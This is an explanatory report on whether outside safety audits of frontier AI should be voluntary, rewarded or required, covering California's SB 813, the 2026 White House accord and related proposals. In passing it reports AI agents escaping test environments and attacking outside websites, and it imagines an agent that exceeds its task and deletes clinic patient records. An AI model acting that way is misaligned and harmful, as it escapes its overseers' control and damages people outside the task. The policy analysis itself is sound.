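# Third-Party Safety Oversight of Powerful AI: Condition for Operating or Voluntary Practice

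## What outside safety oversight is, and four ways the law can treat it

Third-party safety oversight of AI means that a body other than an AI company or its customers tests or checks the company's models and safety practices. Today this happens mostly by invitation, and the companies that build the most capable models have a large say in which outsiders do the checking, what they see and what they may publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees. Lawmakers in Congress and several US states are weighing whether to leave the practice as it is, reward it, require it, or forbid companies to operate without it.

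### Frontier models and the risks at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides how to use and release it. Frontier models are commonly defined either by performance or by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce the model. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it trails the state of the art by no more than a year on a broad set of capability tests. Several laws instead set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Compute is easier to measure, but Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it is closer to what people worry about.

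Frontier AI laws focus on severe harms. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a 2025 law on large AI developers, uses the term "catastrophic risk". According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the term covers incidents that kill at least 50 people, involve a chemical or biological weapon, or cause theft or damage worth over $1 billion.

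A model can contribute to harm on that scale through misuse, for example when a person uses it for a cyberattack or asks it for help with a biological weapon. It can also do so through loss of control, where the model acts in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended and that people cannot readily stop. Jefferson Public Radio reported that in 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and attacked outside websites and companies. A third route is theft. A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without the safeguards that the developer runs around it.

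Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine slower harms too, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, but the proposals for mandatory oversight mainly concern catastrophes.

### Who does the checking

Developers test their own models before anyone else can, with full access and the best knowledge of the system. But they also face launch deadlines and competition. The Center for Democracy and Technology's explainer *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives the usual reasons for adding outside assessment: fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise.

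An independent third party reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control, and can stand by them when the developer dislikes them. Hiring outsiders does not by itself make a check independent. Suppose a developer hires a security firm to attack its new model for two weeks. The testers work for another company, but this is contract work rather than independent oversight, because the developer chose the question, owns the report and can withhold it.

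Payment alone does not determine which of these an arrangement is. The California Legislature's *SB 813* (2026), a law on the recognition of AI auditors, requires the state agency in charge to consider the payment terms and the auditor's dependence on the company it assesses. The auditor may accept reasonable market rates from that company, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor must also have no operational or management dependence on the company.

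Real cases can be hard to classify. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI model credits, which OpenAI provided for free. METR was not a contractor in the ordinary sense, but it relied on the company it was investigating for an expensive resource.

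An assessor, then, is any outside person or body that evaluates or audits: a firm, a nonprofit, a university group or a government institute.

### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An audit checks a developer's claims, practices or systems against a stated standard and ends in a signed finding.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, evaluate some models before release. Brundage and colleagues note that these evaluations have found safety problems that developers then fixed. In a simple evaluation, a tester might give the model a simulated company network, ask it to break in, repeat the exercise a hundred times and report how often it succeeded. The result describes that model with those tools and safeguards. It does not show whether the company guards the model's weights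 properly or keeps its promises.

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, explores one kind of audit, in which an independent party assesses whether a developer is following its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models. For example, a company might promise in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before every major release, with sign-off by a named executive. The auditor, who might never use the model, would ask for the test records, compare their dates with the release date, interview the executive and sign a statement that the company did or did not comply.

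Audits and evaluations can therefore reach different conclusions. A company with a dangerous model can pass an audit if its framework promises very little. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deployment. An auditor could confirm this, but people would learn little from it. The value of an audit therefore depends heavily on the standard and who wrote it. The standard may be the developer's own framework, a statute or the industry's best practice. Under the Obernolte-Trahan bill, a federal proposal, the government would set it. CAISI, working with other agencies and outside experts, would decide what counts as acceptable risk, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

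Terms in this field are used inconsistently, "verification" most of all, so the label on a proposal is a poor guide to what the assessor would do. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for training compute. Their "frontier AI audit" also includes evaluations of the company's systems. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, uses "independent verification" in its article *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* to mean examining the models themselves, as in a crash test, rather than reviewing a company's paperwork. The "covered AI audit" in SB 813, by contrast, is a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

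Oversight also varies in depth. An assessor with "black-box" access can only put questions to the model and read its answers, while one with "white-box" access can also examine the weights, the training data and other internals. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far a sceptical outsider can rely on a given audit.

### Two senses of accreditation

Accreditation is formal recognition that a body meets a standard. But people use the word, along with "certification" and "licensing", for recognizing two different things.

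When a state recognises an assessor, it vouches only for the assessor's competence and independence. This does not certify the developers or models that the assessor examines. Someone can instead recognise a developer or its model, which amounts to stating that the company or product has itself met a safety standard.

The history of SB 813 contains both. Earlier drafts, which the California Legislature later rewrote, would have had the state's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications, and to withdraw the certificate from any that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, one draft gave the developer an affirmative defence to liability. A later draft gave the developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume the developer had been careful until the injured person proved otherwise.

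The version that became law in September 2026 recognises only assessors. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency must also post a prominent statement that publishing its criteria does not endorse any AI system or model. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to a framework for "certifying" these organisations, which means certifying the auditors.

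New York's *A. 11636*, a bill on frontier developers, uses "accredited" in the same way. A state office would write the rules for revoking a verifier's accreditation and could bar the verifier's employees from taking a job with a frontier developer for some time after they leave the verifier.

### Four legal treatments

The law can treat outside oversight in four main ways. What happens when a developer refuses to let an outside assessor examine a new frontier model that is almost ready depends on which one applies.

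Oversight may be voluntary, meaning the developer makes a safety promise that no law requires and can withdraw it. Safety frameworks began this way. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature recorded that the major developers had already adopted them as an industry best practice. A developer that declines voluntary oversight breaks no law and may train, use and release its model as planned. Any consequences come from customers, investors, its own staff or the press.

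A disclosure law does not change this by itself. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to let in a private assessor. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and empowering government bodies to verify what they claim.

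The law can also keep oversight optional and reward companies that choose it. In the model that Fathom advocates, companies that opt in earn a trusted signal and some legal clarity. The reward can be large, like the presumption of reasonable care in the draft of SB 813, or small, as in the enacted version, where an audit that follows the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A developer that declines an optional audit can still operate, and SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO as a condition of developing or deploying AI. The developer does lose the reward, so it will have no such audit to present in court if its model later injures someone.

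An audit duty goes further by requiring developers to have an audit, but permission to operate does not depend on the result. A developer that refuses breaks the law, and the state can seek a fine or another penalty, but the model can stay in use meanwhile. Illinois has an audit law, and California came close to passing one. A California Assembly committee analysis of the July 2025 draft of SB 53 describes annual third-party audits of whether developers comply with their own safety protocols, with a delay to let the young auditing industry grow. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

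The remaining option is to make outside oversight a condition for operating. A developer may not train, use or release a covered model unless the required oversight is in place or, in a stricter version, unless the model or the developer has passed it. If a developer goes ahead anyway, the training, use or release is itself unlawful, so the state can act against it, for example by ordering the developer to stop, instead of only penalizing the developer for skipping the audit.

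If the law only requires oversight to be in place, a developer could cooperate fully with the assessors, receive an alarming report and launch anyway, unless another rule lets an official intervene. If the law requires the developer to pass the assessment, the assessor, or a regulator relying on the assessor's judgment, decides whether the launch can go ahead.

"Mandatory" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either an audit duty or a condition for operating. Which one a bill contains depends on whether the model can still legally operate right after a missed or failed audit.

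### The stage at which oversight applies

Oversight can apply to a model at four stages. During training, the developer runs the computation that produces the model. During internal deployment, the company's staff use the model, whether or not they later release it, and may use it to help build the next one. Release makes the model available to customers or the public. Continued operation covers everything after release, including updates, new tools and newly discovered weaknesses.

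The stage matters because some risks arise before release, and a rule that starts at release would come too late for those. Outsiders mostly can't misuse a model until its release unless they steal it, which they can do as soon as there are weights worth copying. A developer can lose control of a model during tests or internal use. Internal deployment is also where one would expect to see recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

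Many proposals tie review to a model's release, which has the advantage of being a definite event. Third Way's memo *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models in the United States before they reach the public. SB 53 already applies before release, since it requires developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, though they assess that risk themselves. California's November 2026 recommendations, which are not law, would extend independent testing to every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

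After release, findings go out of date because developers keep changing their models and the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the assessment may mislead within days or weeks. They propose that each audit state the conditions under which it holds. They also propose combining periodic deep reviews with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and with automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

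Under a condition for operating, the consequences of refusing an assessor also depend on the stage the condition covers. If it covers training, a developer that refuses cannot lawfully produce the model. If it covers only release, staff may go on using the model they have trained, and someone may still try to steal it. If it covers continued operation, the developer may have to withdraw a service that customers' businesses depend on. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to copy, can hardly be withdrawn, so a condition must apply by the time of release to keep it out of circulation.

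## The case for keeping outside oversight voluntary

Supporters of voluntary oversight mostly accept that outsiders should test frontier models. They object to the government requiring it, and above all to a developer needing an assessor's approval before it can launch a model. The Trump administration takes this position. In September 2026 it signed an accord with six AI companies that includes a promise to bring in outside auditors. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them on that occasion.

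Some arguments for voluntary oversight weaken as testing methods improve, so they justify delaying a requirement rather than granting a permanent exemption. Others would hold even if the methods were excellent.

### Reasons to wait for better methods

One common argument is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. Trade groups made this argument when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on AI accountability. According to NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), the technology trade association TechNet called mandating third-party audits premature, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association called such audits an immature way to detect bias. Another commenter, writing about AI in employment, argued that there were no accepted standards for measuring bias and that a mandate might deepen mistrust.

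Catastrophic risk is a different problem from bias in hiring or insurance, but frontier testing also has gaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found that only seven addressed how to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. This step matters because a dangerous model can look harmless if the tester gives it poor tools or too few attempts.

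Supporters also worry that a law would lock in whatever methods exist when it passes. Suppose a 2023 statute had required every frontier model to pass a written test on dangerous chemistry. Developers would have trained for that test, and assessors would have hired chemists to run it. Neither would have had much reason to work on AI agents that break into other companies' systems, which became an urgent problem in 2026. A pass would also have reassured people more than it should have.

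Another argument for voluntary oversight is expertise. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that developers have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack. To write a good test for a new model, a regulator would probably have to ask the developer how the model works and where it is likely to fail. This is a decent reason to let developers help design the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether anyone tests at all. The same article endorses the principle that management should not be the only judge of its own controls.

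Much of the disagreement is about whether an audit requirement can come before the things audits depend on. NTIA argued that requiring independent evaluations, where warranted, would itself encourage stronger evaluation methods, since developers would have to pay for them. By contrast, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's proposed blueprint for federal regulation, argues that the blueprint's main requirements, including third-party audits, depend on prerequisites that the blueprint leaves unstated. If that is right, a legislature that starts with the audit requirement may get audits of little value.

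But outside assessors learn by working on real frontier models, and under a voluntary system they get only as much practice as developers allow. Unless someone funds work on assessment methods and gives assessors access to the models, the wait for those methods to mature could last indefinitely.

### Reasons that would outlast better methods

AI changes faster than legislatures act. National Law Review warns that a framework that prescribes every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. Companies can revise their own rules faster, and METR found that all twelve frameworks provide for updates. For example, the September accord, which calls for companies to keep their models from hacking other systems, came in the same year as the incidents that made such hacking a public concern.

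This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute. It is weaker against a statute that requires an audit but lets an agency set the criteria, which the agency could revise as models change. Agencies can also be slow, but a supporter of voluntary oversight would need to show that they are too slow to be useful.

Another argument is that openness already earns companies customers and a better reputation. The accord's signatories say their controls and audits will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. There is some evidence of demand for such audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, describes a new joint product from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established type of report on a company's security controls, with quarterly technical testing of AI agents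 by assessors. Desai calls the product a promising step, though her firm sells AI audits and benefits from the demand.

But buyers care most about harms to themselves. A bank that buys an AI agent wants to know whether it will leak the bank's data, and has much less reason to pay extra for evidence that the underlying model won't help a stranger build a weapon. The victims of a catastrophe would mostly be people who never bought anything from the developer. Even customers who want an audit may struggle to tell a rigorous one from a lax one. One commenter told NTIA that market incentives, if they have any effect, probably favour lax audits. Better testing methods would help buyers tell audits apart, but would not make them care about harm to strangers.

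A mandatory six-week review could also shorten an American developer's lead over international rivals by six weeks, while a Chinese competitor that stays out of the US market would face no such delay. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the administration as focused on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and on removing regulation it considers burdensome.

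Yet the administration has not treated speed as decisive. CSIS recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying an order that would allow the release of models with major security implications only after they had "been proven safe". The order issued in June made the reviews voluntary, but that same month the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. Apparently it would accept a serious commercial cost to an American developer when it thought the security risk was large enough. Competition therefore seems to be a reason to keep reviews short and limit them to the riskiest models. It would rule out mandatory review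 only if even a short delay were worse than the risks the review might catch.

### What developers have offered so far

AI companies have made voluntary commitments to governments since at least 2023, when President Biden brokered one set in July and another in September, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The July commitments included testing models before release, partly with independent experts.

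At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. According to METR, they agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and reducing severe risks. A few companies had started publishing these protocols, the safety frameworks described earlier, in September 2023. CSIS ranks the Seoul commitments among the lightest-touch of the nine approaches it compared. It sees this as a sign that companies want flexible rules they can fit to their own products and business models, not as proof that they want to do as little as possible.

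By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. In METR's comparison, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve address accountability in some form, which METR defines as an intention to use internal and external oversight. An intention is weaker than a promise to let a particular assessor in by a particular date. These counts also don't show whether companies have kept their promises.

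Developers have also agreed to let the government test their models before release. CSIS reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements are probably the best example that supporters of voluntary oversight have, because the testers bring national security expertise that developers may lack.

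The wider federal review scheme has been less open. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August 2026 that officials had finished a framework for voluntary model reviews but would not say whether they would publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing that day. In September a coalition called for the framework's release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed to see it while considering its own rules. The secrecy especially weakens the argument from reputation, because customers and journalists can't reward a company for passing a review, or criticise it for declining one, if they don't know what the review involves.

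### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now officially uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord covers more than machines that surpass humans. The executives who signed were chief executives Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

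The one-page accord has four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met members of the administration's AI task force on December 3 and agreed on the first dates for each layer.

| Layer | Promise in September | Date agreed in December |
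|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 |
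| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | "Aim to" meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance |

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review notes that it creates no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and sets up no government certification. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves. A company that misses the December 31 deadline will not be fined, though it will face some embarrassment and perhaps displeasure from the White House.

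The promise of an outside audit is also vague. Kumari observes in *US AI accord* that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Desai adds that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore hire the firm that helped design its controls, limit the audit's scope and still claim to have kept its promise. The auditor also checks only whether the controls work "as intended", so modest controls could pass.

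Under the December dates, the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls being audited. This could work well if the auditors help to expose gaps early, but it could also leave the first audits with little to measure against. No deadline had passed by early December, so the accord had not yet produced a finding that anyone could examine. Still, the dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement.

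The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. This could solve some of the problems with the audits, but Crowell & Moring warn that it may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination by AI companies to "pace" development. Competitors who agree to hold back a product until it passes a shared test may look like a cartel to a court. Government rules would reduce this risk, so it counts against voluntary standards.

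### Evaluators inside the companies

Earlier in September, Amodei had proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies, and OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. With enough access, an embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and internal deployment and notice when the developer changes its safeguards. An evaluator who gets a finished model two weeks before launch learns little about how staff used it in the months before.

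How much an embedded evaluator adds depends on the terms. The evaluator needs to see the company's unreleased models and incident records, and to be able to report a serious problem without the company's permission. Working alongside the same people every day may make it harder to criticise them. If the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it, and will be most tempted to do so when the evaluator finds serious problems.

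In December, the accord's signatories agreed on dates for an external auditor but not for embedded evaluators, so a company could meet every date without giving an outsider a permanent place inside the company.

### Who still holds the position

Some business groups have opposed mandates in principle. In comments to NTIA, the Developers Alliance wrote that accountability measures "should be voluntary, and risk should be self-assessed", and the Business Roundtable wanted government to let industry assess itself. TechNet objected only that a mandate was premature, which leaves room for one later.

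The leading developers' positions are harder to classify. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, but the company also told NTIA's inquiry that voluntary commitments should suffice, at least on issues such as pre-deployment testing. In its 2026 blueprint, OpenAI supports federal third-party audits. NTIA cites Anthropic among the commenters who recommended mandatory red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But CSIS places Anthropic's later proposal for a transparency law among the lightest-touch approaches it examined.

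In the accord, all six companies accept that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This commits them to nothing, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that oversight should stay voluntary permanently. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards.

The administration may also revise its view. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in October and commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days to produce its own answers on how the government should handle AI, so they are due around February 2027, shortly after the last of the accord's first deadlines.

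## The case for optional audits by state-approved assessors

The White House accord lets each company decide who counts as a qualified auditor, and offers little to a company that picks a strict one. Supporters of optional audits want to fix both problems without making audits mandatory. The state would approve the assessors, and a developer that chose to hire one could gain a better position in court, cheaper insurance or access to customers who insist on an audit. California's SB 813 takes this approach.

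### The theory of regulatory markets

The theory comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on legal and regulatory design, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They propose that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to secure them. These regulators would compete for companies' business, which would give them a reason to find better and cheaper methods. The government would supervise them and could revoke the licence of any that did its job badly.

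For self-driving cars, for example, the government might set a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles. One private regulator might rely on simulations and another on data from the cars' sensors, and either could improve its methods without waiting for a new statute. If the cars that one regulator oversees crash too often, the government can see this and act.

Assessors of frontier AI are harder to supervise in this way because catastrophes, unlike crashes, are too rare to judge assessors by. An assessor with poor methods could have a clean record for years. The government would have to judge the methods themselves, which takes some of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

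Optional audits also depart from the theory, because Hadfield and Clark would have governments require companies to buy regulatory services. A company could choose its regulator but could not go without one. Hadfield was later one of four experts who advised on California's November 2026 recommendations, which the Governor of California contrasts with Washington's voluntary approach. The recommendations call for mandatory oversight, which is closer to her original proposal than SB 813 is.

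### How SB 813 changed

In the first version of SB 813, from March 2025, the defence for certified models covered claims for personal injury and property damage, except those alleging intentional misconduct. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a legislative analysis, gives an example. A developer gets its self-driving software certified and sells it to a fleet operator. The operator notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under this version of the bill, the family could not hold either company liable.

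The committee also worried that assessors competing for clients would lower their standards, with loss of designation as the only penalty. The Attorney General could not modify an assessor's plan, and each assessor would audit its own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become an assessor and thought only a few organisations would qualify.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection, and the bill went through several more rewrites.

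| Version | Who approves assessors | What approved assessors do | What the developer gains in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Certify AI models and applications | A defence to liability, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Certify AI models and applications | A presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person can rebut |
| January 2026 | A new state AI commission | Certify AI models and applications | No listed protection |
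| July 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | Audit against the commission's standards | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |
| September 2026 (signed) | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks, without issuing a state-backed certificate | The same clause as in July |

The trade association TechNet opposed the first version, which offered a very large reward. It also opposed the January version, saying the scheme "lacks clear incentives", according to a California Legislature floor analysis.

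The July version of the bill came closest to a regulatory market. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes two sets of standards, a minimum based on state law and an "advanced" one for systems that substantially exceed it. The Omidyar Network, a supporter, wrote that the state would set the desired outcomes and accredited experts would verify that AI systems met them. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-member commission could not have the expertise this would require in medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI.

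Legislators then removed the commission and the two sets of standards. The bill passed the Assembly 67 to 6, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records, and nobody in the Senate voted against it. The signed law specifies how an agency should choose assessors, but no longer requires the agency to set a safety standard for AI systems. The law therefore omits the first step in Hadfield and Clark's scheme, in which the government decides what outcomes assessors should check for.

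### What the signed law does

An assessor that wants the state to designate it as an IVO must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account problems such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors generally.

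Governor Newsom's September order moved the deadline for the agency's criteria from January 2028 to May 1, 2027, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026). California has no IVOs yet, and nobody can tell how many organisations will apply or how many developers will hire them.

An IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature each year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The law, as published by the California Legislature, requires the report to summarise the IVO's standards and methods. The report must also describe changes to the information in the IVO's application, and any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

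These reports need not include what the IVO found at the companies it assessed, so the agency will have no results to compare and will find it hard to spot a lenient assessor. For example, it could learn that an IVO had changed its funding, but not that the IVO had passed every client. The 2025 version required more, including information on certifications and on whether existing safeguards were adequate.

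To avoid duplicate work, the law also requires the agency to accept, where practicable, earlier audits done for substantially similar requirements, provided they satisfy California's own. Mondaq expects this to save money for companies that already have audits under established standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. These companies would still need to check for gaps. For example, an ISO 42001 audit might establish that a company has a process for reviewing risks without testing whether its newest model can break into a computer network.

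### Two developers in court

Suppose that in 2029 two developers, Alder and Birch, sell AI agents that do routine computer maintenance. Alder has paid for an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813, and Birch has not. Each company's agent goes beyond its task at a different medical clinic and deletes patient records. Both clinics sue for negligence, so each must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss.

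Under the first version of the bill, Alder could have defeated the claim by showing that its agent was certified at the time. Under the May 2025 version, the court would have presumed that Alder took reasonable care until the clinic produced evidence to the contrary. Under the signed law, Alder can offer the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care, but the clinic still has a normal chance of winning. The clinic might show that the auditor never examined the agent's access to files, or that Alder changed the agent after the audit.

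Birch has no audit, but it can use its own test records to show that it was careful. SB 813 does not make a company liable solely for failing to comply with a standard, so Birch is in much the same position as before the law passed.

Alder may not have gained much either. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a defendant had complied with industry standards. If so, the clause mostly confirms existing practice, though the clinic's lawyers should find it harder to argue that the audit is irrelevant.

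The clause's meaning is also unclear. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the text does not require that an audit help the developer. If the auditor had warned Alder that its agents could delete files outside their task, and Alder had ignored the warning, the audit could be the clinic's best evidence. The clause refers only to "the fact that an audit has been performed", so lawyers could argue about whether it also covers the findings, and whether a court may hold the lack of an audit against Birch.

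It is also unclear which audits count. The clause requires an audit to follow "a standard identified under this chapter", but does not require an IVO to have carried it out. The July version had a commission to publish such standards. With the commission gone, the agency may have to decide which standards qualify, or courts may have to decide case by case.

These uncertainties could deter some developers from buying an audit. A company that expects a good report has a modest reason to buy one, while a company that expects a bad report has a reason not to, since a future plaintiff could use the report.

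### Insurance and procurement

Insurers could reward audits even without a special rule in court. An insurer bases its premium partly on how often it expects to pay claims, but it cannot easily see how carefully a developer works. Suppose it expects a 2% annual chance of a $100 million claim from an unaudited developer and a 1% chance from an audited one. Its expected annual cost is $2 million for the first and $1 million for the second, so it could offer the audited developer a discount large enough to pay for a decent audit. The insurer also has good reason to want an honest audit, because it loses money if the auditor misses something.

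But insurance depends on liability. The first version of SB 813 would have blocked most lawsuits against certified developers, leaving them with much less need for insurance. Insurance also works poorly for the largest harms. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurers have few past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of another. They would probably care more about whether an agent deletes customers' files than about whether a model helps someone build a weapon.

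Investors could also add some pressure. Mondaq advises them to ask whether a company has had an audit, what the auditor found and how the company fixed any problems.

Procurement is a more direct incentive, since a large customer can refuse to buy from a developer that hasn't been audited. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that gaining the trust of customers and government purchasing officers might be enough of a reward, even without protection from lawsuits. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) describes an order to explore stronger safety and privacy standards for AI companies that sell to the state. California could accept an IVO's audit as evidence that a company meets such standards.

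A government that requires audits of the AI developers it buys from restricts its own choices. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had written a procurement standard. He said parts of it would delay projects and raise their cost. A frontier developer with customers around the world could probably afford to lose California's business, so the requirement would work better if the federal government or many large companies set it too.

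### What hospital accreditation suggests

American hospitals show how a customer that is too important to lose can lead organisations to accept outside safety checks. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A hospital can prove that it meets them through an inspection by a state agency, or through accreditation by a federally approved private body, the best known of which is the Joint Commission. Accreditation is formally voluntary, but it gives hospitals access to money that most of them can't do without.

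*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, a 2018 BMJ study by Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, compared 3,337 privately accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected by states. It used the records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over who were admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions or six common types of surgery. It compared deaths and readmissions within 30 days, adjusted for patients' risk, and patients' ratings of their care.

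Among medical patients, 10.2% died at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones, a difference that was not statistically significant by the study's threshold. Among surgical patients, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. Medical patients were readmitted slightly less often at accredited hospitals (22.4% against 23.2%, a statistically significant difference), but surgical patients were not. Patients rated state-inspected hospitals slightly higher, at 3.4 stars against 3.2. Death and readmission rates did not differ significantly between hospitals that used the Joint Commission and those that used its competitors.

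Hospitals with private assessors did about as well as those with public inspectors, which is mildly encouraging for private assessment. But the study was observational, so other differences between the hospitals may have hidden an effect or created one. It also compared only two kinds of inspection, so it doesn't show how much either improves on no inspection.

Hospital accreditation is a better precedent for letting companies choose between private and public assessors than for letting them go without. The state still inspects a hospital that declines accreditation but wants Medicare payments, while a developer that declines an audit under SB 813 isn't assessed at all. About three quarters of the hospitals in the study chose private accreditation, but they had Medicare payments at stake, a far larger reward than SB 813 offers.

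### The developers that stay away

The obvious objection to optional audits is that only careful developers will volunteer. A careless developer has more to fix and more to fear from a written report, and may care less about its reputation. In 2025, a coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute told legislators that the best option was to require AI developers to accept regulation, as makers of other potentially dangerous products must.

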